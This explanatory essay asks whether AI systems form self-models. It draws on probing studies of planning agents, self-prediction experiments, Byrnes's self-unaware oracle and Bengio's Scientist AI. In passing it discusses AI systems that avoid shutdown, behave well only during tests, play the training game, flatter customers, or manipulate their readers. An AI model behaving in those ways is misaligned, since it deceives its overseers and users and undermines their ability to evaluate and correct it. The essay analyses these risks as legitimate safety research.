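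The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. They scored the predictions for each direction by F1, which combines the share of true cases a probe detects with the share of its predictions that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Using the last layer's memory for a square and its neighbours, the probes scored about 0.87 on each direction of the agent's movement and 0.92 or 0.93 on those of the boxes. The same kind of probe applied to the raw board scored at most 0.35 for the agent and 0.42 for the boxes.

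Bush and colleagues then altered the code. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for stepping onto the long route at its start. With the patterns added in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle in 98.8 percent of cases. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 27.8 percent, though results varied widely between patterns. In puzzles with two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

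While the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the moves it encoded also became better predictions of what it later did. In the examples they examined, the network extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Together, these findings are very strong evidence that the agent has a plan and uses it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar Sokoban network stores and builds its plans. Each memory channel holds one number per square, and in many channels a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. When the researchers stopped 59 such channels from carrying information between steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.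 Learned weights extend a route from one square to the next, and so encode part of how actions change positions.

These weights are stronger for continuing straight ahead than for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. This tendency is part of its policy, and Taufeeque and colleagues could discover it by examining the weights that build the plan. But nothing they describe suggests that the network represents it as a tendency of its own.

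A map of future moves also leaves out most of what a policy model would contain. For every square the agent won't visit again, the probe's correct output is "never", but a policy model would specify what the agent would do if it were there. The Sokoban probes couldn't have found this information because their labels came from what the agent actually did, so the network may still contain it.

An experimenter could test for a policy model by copying a puzzle, moving the agent to a square it would otherwise never visit, and recording its next move. A probe would then have to predict that move from activations in the original run. Since the agent usually plays well, the probe could often succeed even if the network encoded only the best move from each square. The test should therefore concentrate on squares from which the agent makes a mistake or chooses between equally good moves. The case for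 a policy model would be strong if the probe predicted these choices better than the same probe on the raw board or an untrained network did, and if changing the encoded move altered the agent's decision about whether to go to that square.

### Plans in a language model

The evidence from the language model that navigated text mazes is weaker. Arghal and colleagues decoded its next move with about 66 percent accuracy, but they used activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning. With activations from before the reasoning, they decoded the next move with only 41.5 percent accuracy, but the map with about 75 percent, compared with 60 percent afterwards. From the earlier activations, they could predict the next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases and the next seven in 3.8 percent. Guessing each move independently at random would get all five right 0.1 percent of the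 time, but this baseline is too low for an agent that often walks in a straight line.

The decoded map helps to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal. If the rest is not due to chance, the agent often moved sensibly given a mistaken idea of where things were. Its inaccurate world model can explain those errors without supposing that it misjudged its own behaviour.

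Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the places their probes had read did not change the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either in the description of the maze or just before the answer. The study therefore shows that the probes could predict upcoming moves, but not that the model uses the particular code they read.

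### Does planning already require a self-model?

There is a good argument that a planner must represent its own policy. The value of a first step depends on what the agent does afterwards, so an agent can't compare two first steps without assuming something about its later choices. Suppose the maze agent can take a shortcut of 6 steps or a safe route of 12. The shortcut includes a junction where the agent goes the wrong way half the time, and a wrong turn adds 20 steps. On average the shortcut takes 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 steps, so the agent should take the safe route, but it can work this out only by predicting its own mistakes at the junction.

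*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this idea into a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Ordinary model-based agents predict only how the environment will respond to a given action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a theoretical agent called Self-AIXI, which uses a self-model together with an environment model instead of the usual search through future actions. The paper suggests that people plan in a similar way, because we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

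The reply is that a plan is about actions, not about the planner. Directions to a station list the turns to take, and they are the same whoever follows them. A planner must assume something about its later moves, but it can assume that it will make the best ones. In the maze, this planner would count 6 steps for the shortcut and choose it, which is bad planning for an agent with this weakness but is still planning.

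The Sokoban results favour the reply. When Bush and colleagues gave their network boards with no agent on them, it still formed routes from boxes to targets. The network stores its plan as directions attached to squares. They also looked for a code for the network's own action a set number of steps ahead, such as three. Probes that read a whole layer of memory did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the network apparently doesn't store its plan as a list of its own future actions.

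A probe on one agent's activations can also decode another agent's future actions. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment with two agents that had to choose between three corridors without colliding. A probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor the other was heading for. Its F1 rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's pattern to the memory didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour, so the agent may not have used that pattern. The two agents also had the same weights, so if one predicted the other by working out what it would do in the other's place, it would be using the same model for both agents.

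An agent can therefore plan without a self-model, but it needs one to plan well when it won't reliably do what its plan assumes, because it makes mistakes, acts partly at random or expects its policy to change. An agent that carries out its plans exactly gains little from predicting itself.

### Asking a model what it would do

An experimenter can describe a situation to a language model and ask how it would respond. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes experiments in which models were trained to answer such questions about themselves. One experiment compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second, stronger model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better on new questions. If both had learned only from the examples, the stronger model should have predicted better.

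Another experiment made a change to a language model like the change from 0.9 to 0.5 at the door. After the model had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by further training, and the model's predictions shifted towards the new behaviour. Predictions based on a stored description of the old policy wouldn't have shifted, so the result suggests that they drew on the current policy.

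Researchers still dispute what kind of self-knowledge this involves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a competing study, which argued that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and the study found no advantage for self-prediction beyond that similarity. The summary concludes that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that these results don't show explicit awareness of their own processing.

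This dispute matters less for whether language models have a model of their policy. A language model might answer the question by processing the imagined situation much as it would a real one and reporting the result. Its prediction would then reflect any change in its weights, even if it kept no separate record of its habits. It would still be using its policy to predict itself in a situation it isn't in, which the door's folded predictor can't do, and it wouldn't need to know how it arrived at the answer.

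A model that usually acts sensibly can seem to have this ability, because it can often predict its own behavior by working out the sensible thing to do. Predicting its odd habits is a better test. In one set of mazes used by Arghal and colleagues, which had a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. A model that only worked out the best route would predict a pickup only when the key lay on that route. A model with accurate knowledge of its policy would predict a pickup in about one run in six, and would lower this figure if further training removed the habit.

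## Keeping domain-restricted systems free of self-models

Some AI safety proposals aim for a system that never learns what it is. Such a system could hardly plan to avoid a shutdown, behave well only during tests, or word its answers to steer the people who read them. Cotra's training game, for example, requires a model that knows people are training it. One approach is a domain-restricted system, whose data and task cover a single subject, such as protein structures or formal proofs, so that it doesn't learn about people or itself. A more ambitious approach is to let the system learn about the whole world but try to keep it from recognising itself there.

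### An oracle with no concept of "me"

Steven Byrnes proposed the ambitious version in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a July 2019 blog post. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting hidden parts of its data, perhaps the whole internet, from the visible parts. It might be a distant descendant of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its world model would not mark the system itself, any part of it, or its effects as special.

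The oracle could still have a lot of information about itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it could learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, and it might even read its own source code. But it wouldn't conclude that the project is "me". Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, and compared this to David Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". In Perry's supermarket example, the oracle could know everything about the shopper with the torn sack and still not check its own cart, because it wouldn't know that it was that shopper.

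To find a cure for cancer, the operators would have a program search the world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. They would then test that treatment themselves. Byrnes thought that a system that didn't know it was a calculation running in the physical world could not manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself.

Byrnes saw a complication with repeated use. After newspapers report the cure, the most likely way for someone to cure Alzheimer's disease may be for scientists to ask the oracle in Mexico. The system would then have to predict that oracle's answer, and if it wrongly expected a manipulative answer, it would output one. Byrnes considered this error extremely unlikely but suggested asking for a cure discovered by people with no access to an AI oracle.

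### The objection that nobody knows how to build it

A commenter on the post thought such an oracle would probably be safe, but said nobody had any idea how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training may well produce the self-knowledge the designers want to exclude. The commenter didn't see how anyone could tell in advance whether it would.

Byrnes replied that a known algorithm could search a huge but finite set of predictive models for the one that best fits the internet. He suggested that if the designers did this right, the best model might not reflect on itself. This doesn't answer the objection, because the commenter was asking how to do it right.

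The exchange did lead him to correct one of his examples, a computer running Solomonoff induction, which is an idealised method that predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it. He had thought it obvious that this computer would not represent itself, but he now accepted that the question was whether the predictive program it selected would do so. Similarly, in ordinary training, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights has no self-model, but the network it produces could have one.

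Another commenter suggested removing every feedback loop that carries information about the system, but doubted that anyone could do it. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that anonymised its customer data to the legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

Byrnes agreed that this kind of cleaning was very hard. He pointed out that to learn that its decisions have effects, a system needs both a record of its decisions, such as "I wrote 0 into this register", and knowledge of their results. He proposed blocking the record by keeping information about the machine's own operation out of the world model, and treated this as a computer security problem.

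About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He also suspected that it would make the world model worse, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He now relied instead on the operators choosing all the training data in advance, stopping the learning before using the system, and asking only about imaginary worlds without advanced AI. Training would then adjust the network to do better on data it had already seen, and wouldn't reward it for making future data easier to predict. He later became less confident in this argument and added that the direction no longer excited him.

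Lacking a self-model is also probably not enough to make a system safe. Such a system can't plan for its own survival, but people may still select it for traits that help it survive. One commenter gave the example of evolution, which has no awareness of itself but has filled the world with things that keep evolving. Evolution keeps changes that happen to work. An oracle with fixed weights can't do that by itself, but its owners can. If a company keeps the oracles that customers like and retires the rest, after a few rounds the remaining oracles may all flatter customers, even if none of them has a model of the competition.

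### Scientist AI and knowledge of its own effects

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have taken a similar approach with Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The 2025 version was to have no built-in situational awareness and no memory of earlier questions. Bengio and his colleagues recognised that a question could reveal facts about the system, so they suggested that users avoid mentioning the AI or, if that wasn't possible, stipulate that it had no influence on the world. They also warned that a user could restore situational awareness by including the system's answers and new observations in later questions.

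Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep the lack of memory but require the system to learn about the effects of its own answers. An operator might ask how likely a bank run would be if the system published a 70 percent chance of one. They write the system's answer to such a question as

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where y is the event, x is the context, and do(Q̃ = q) means that somebody sets the published answer to q.

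The system needs information about the effects of its outputs to forecast accurately, because publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true. The safety mechanism needs this information too. Before the system publishes an answer, a guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

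Safety now depends on what Bengio and colleagues call disinterest, meaning that the predictor has no stake in what its answers bring about. Training may correct a predictor for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but it may not favour a predictor because its published answers prevent bank runs. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

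Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. They argue that both quantities should be small, but they don't measure either for a real system. They also acknowledge that one of their central training requirements is hard to check from a system's outputs. *AI Safety* (2026) combines a predictor of this kind with independent verification and operational controls on the system around it.

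### Four things a designer might exclude

The 2026 predictor represents its own published answers, so whether it has a self-model depends on which kind is meant. A designer who wants "no self-model" could be asking for any of these:

1. The system has no self-state variables.
2. It doesn't mark any body as self.
3. It has no model of its own policy.
4. It doesn't know that it is a trained system.

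The table shows whether different systems could meet each requirement and still do their jobs.

| Exclude | Maze agent | Robot controller | Protein or theorem model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-state variables | No | Only for fixed routines | Yes, since it has no body |
| A body marked as self | Yes, if it is alone | Yes, if it never has to pick itself out | Yes |
| A model of its own policy | Yes, but it may plan badly around its own mistakes | Usually | Yes, but a theorem model may search less efficiently |
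| Knowledge of being trained | Yes | Yes, though starting from a language model makes this hard | Yes, with suitable data and starting weights |

A ban on self-state variables would rule out almost all useful navigation. The maze agent could get through some mazes by following a wall, which doesn't require it to track its row and column. But it still has to know whether it has the key, or it can't tell whether to look for the key or the door. A simple robot controller sets the force of a motor by

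F = k(θ* − θ),

where θ* is the angle the joint should reach, θ is its present angle, and k is a constant. Without θ, the controller can't tell whether the joint has arrived. An engineer could programme a fixed series of motor commands instead, but then one bump could throw off all the later movements. The ban would also do little for safety, because knowing that it is at row 2 doesn't help an agent deceive anyone.

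A system with only one body to control doesn't need to mark that body as its own. Leaving out the marker becomes a serious restriction when a robot has to find its own arm in a camera image that also shows another robot's arm. A protein model predicts a molecule's shape from its amino acid sequence, so it has no body to mark.

A theorem model can come close to having a model of its own policy even if its data contains only formal mathematics. Suppose it can prove a statement in two ways. The first requires two lemmas (intermediate results), each of which the model proves 90 percent of the time. The second requires one lemma, which it proves 70 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the first way works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time, so the model should choose the first way.

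All three lemmas may have proofs, so the percentages describe how good this model is at finding them. A model that estimates these percentages has information about its own limits. It might still treat each percentage as a property of the lemma, as with the door that opens 72 percent of the time, and not represent its own behaviour separately. But if, before starting on a lemma, it can predict which steps it would try, it has a model of its own policy.

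A designer who excludes only knowledge of training could therefore miss a model of the policy. Even if the theorem model's data never mentioned AI, the model could still learn to predict what it would do. This ability is probably harmless in a system that knows only mathematics, but it could help a system that also knew about training work out how retraining would change its behaviour.

The language used to question the 2026 Scientist AI predictor includes statements about the predictor's own published answers, even though it has no body to represent. A user could ask it to predict an answer it hasn't given yet. To predict it correctly, it would need some model of how it answers questions, though it could represent the answers as those of one forecaster among many.

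### How facts about training get in

A system in training can learn a fact about that training only if its inputs carry information about the fact and using that information improves its performance. A protein model trained only on amino-acid sequences and measured structures doesn't meet the first condition, because a protein's shape doesn't depend on how engineers train the model.

"This system is in training" is true of every training example, so it can't help the system tell one example from another, and training doesn't directly reward the system for representing it. But a related fact that varies between examples can be useful. Suppose a theorem-proving model gets ten seconds for some problems and a minute for others, with the limit stated above each problem. The model will probably learn to look for short proofs when it has only ten seconds. If all customers give it a minute after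 its release, while the engineers keep testing it with ten seconds, it will behave differently in tests even though it has no representation of what a test is.

The second condition concerns what training encourages. Even useless information can leave traces in the activations, as it does in untrained networks, so the safest approach is to keep it out of the inputs. It could get in by several routes:

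| Route | Example | What the system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the data | A note in a library of proofs credits an AI with finding one | AI systems that prove theorems exist |
| Logs | A file name includes the date and number of a training run | When and how its training took place |
| Its own past outputs | A theorem model trains on proofs it found earlier | Its own habits |
| Visible scores | A game displays the agent's points on the screen | What its trainers reward |
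| Earlier training | Engineers build a robot controller from a language model | Whatever that model learned about AI |
| Questions and instructions | A user tells the system what it is | Its present situation |

Hardware can leak information too. Byrnes gave the deliberately silly example of a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. A system with access to the timing would learn to use the delays to predict hidden data. Dropout is a more realistic case, since it changes a network's activations during training regardless of the data.

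A system's own outputs are hard to keep out of a large dataset. Suppose an oracle trains on a billion words from the internet, and an earlier version of it wrote 1 percent of them. If recognising that version's style saves half a bit per word on those pages, the total saving is 5 million bits, so training would favour recognising it. The oracle might represent the style only as that of some author on the internet. But if it still writes in that style, it has learned something about its own behaviour.

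The Scientist AI design blocks only some of these routes. Bengio and colleagues don't start their predictor from a pretrained language model. They also label most text as something a particular source said, so that the predictor treats claims as evidence to explain. But if people observe the effects of the predictor's answers, those observations may go into the dataset for its successor, which could then learn a lot about systems like itself.

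### Could a predictor infer its own existence from its effects?

Even with all these routes closed, a system's answers may change what it is trying to predict. This is the case the first commenter had in mind. Suppose an oracle forecasts the price of some good, which would be 10 dollars if nobody published a forecast. Buyers react to a published forecast q, so the actual price is

y = 10 + 0.2q.

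If the oracle ignores its influence and publishes 10, the price is 12. After retraining on this result, it publishes 12, and the price is 12.4. Its next forecast is 12.4, and the price is 12.48. The forecasts approach 12.5, which stays correct after publication because 10 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 12.5. Bengio and colleagues impose a similar condition on published answers.

The oracle has learned to allow for its own influence on the price without representing itself. It has learned only that the price is usually higher than the other evidence suggests, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster has a model of itself.

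A separate representation of the forecast's effect becomes useful when the effect changes. If half the buyers stop reading the forecasts, the effect falls to 0.1q and the correct forecast becomes 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.11. An oracle that represents the published forecast as a cause of the price can correct its answer as soon as it learns about the lost readers, while the other oracle needs new price data first. This supports the commenter's argument that a capable predictor benefits from representing itself as part of the world.

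The oracle would still have to recognise that the published forecasts are its own. It might do this much as the humanoid found its silhouette. Suppose its data contains the evidence available each day and the forecasts that several organisations published. If the oracle's own estimates from the evidence match one organisation's forecasts almost every time, it can predict that organisation's next forecast by making its own.

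Byrnes's comparison with Hume doesn't exclude this, because the oracle is comparing third-person information with a calculation of its own. Keeping records of the machine's operation out of the data wouldn't necessarily prevent the comparison, since the estimate is already in the network's activations and later layers can use it. It is less clear whether the match would amount to the thought "that forecaster is me". The oracle might represent only that this forecaster reaches the same results as a certain calculation.

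The argument is much weaker for a domain-restricted system. Predicting a protein's shape doesn't change the shape, and finding a proof doesn't change what follows from the axioms. A protein model could still influence its successor's training data, for example if laboratories choose to measure the proteins whose shapes it predicted with the least confidence. The successor might learn a pattern in how the proteins were selected. But the pattern would do little to help it predict their shapes, so training would be unlikely to teach it where the pattern came from.

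### Testing for an absence

Each of the four requirements needs its own test. Designers can use probes to look for self-state variables, and they can also remove an input, such as a joint sensor, and see what happens. If the robot arm then fails to correct its movements, it was probably relying on that sensor. If it still corrects them, it may be getting the same information from a camera.

Self-finding games like those of De Freitas and colleagues can test whether an agent has a marked body. An agent without one should do no better than chance, but an agent may also fail because the game is unfamiliar or because it has never needed to tell bodies apart. With some practice, it might quickly learn to tell them apart.

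To test for a model of the policy, designers can change the policy and see whether the system's predictions change. For example, they could retrain the part of a theorem-proving model that chooses its next step so that it rarely uses proof by induction, and leave the part that estimates its chances of success unchanged. If its estimates for lemmas that need induction fall before it has tried any of them, the estimates must draw on the current policy. If they stay the same, the model may have no representation of its policy, or it may have a stored description of the old one. The designers could distinguish these cases by checking whether its predictions matched its odd habits before the change.

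To keep a system from learning that it is being trained, designers need to audit its training data. They can search for mentions of AI, names of training runs and copies of the system's earlier outputs. They can also train a second copy without the suspicious material and compare the two. An audit is realistic for a collection of formal proofs, but much less so for the internet. As the advertising company found, removing the obvious identifiers may leave enough clues to work out the rest.

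If none of these tests finds anything, that is only weak evidence that the system has no self-model. A failed probe rules out just one way of reading the activations, and tests can miss behavior that is rare. Suppose that in 1 percent of its uses, a system uses the information that it is trained. It would still show no sign of this in 300 independent tests about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At a million uses a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 cases daily.

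This calculation also assumes that the system isn't playing what Cotra calls the training game. This is very unlikely for a maze agent trained from random weights, but it is a realistic possibility for a theorem model built from a general language model, whose earlier training data may have included text about safety tests.

The results may also stop applying once people start using the system. A protein model may pass every test and then become part of a research assistant that adds memory, web access and instructions describing its role. The assistant could have knowledge that the protein model lacked, so the designers would have to test the whole assistant and repeat the tests whenever they changed it.

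The best evidence that a system has no self-model comes from restricting what goes into it. If a protein model starts from random weights, learns only from sequences and measured structures, and keeps no memory between uses, it has no obvious way to learn that people trained it. Engineers can check these restrictions without interpreting the model's activations. The same restrictions wouldn't keep a theorem model from learning about its own policy, because it can learn from its successes and failures which proofs it tends to find.
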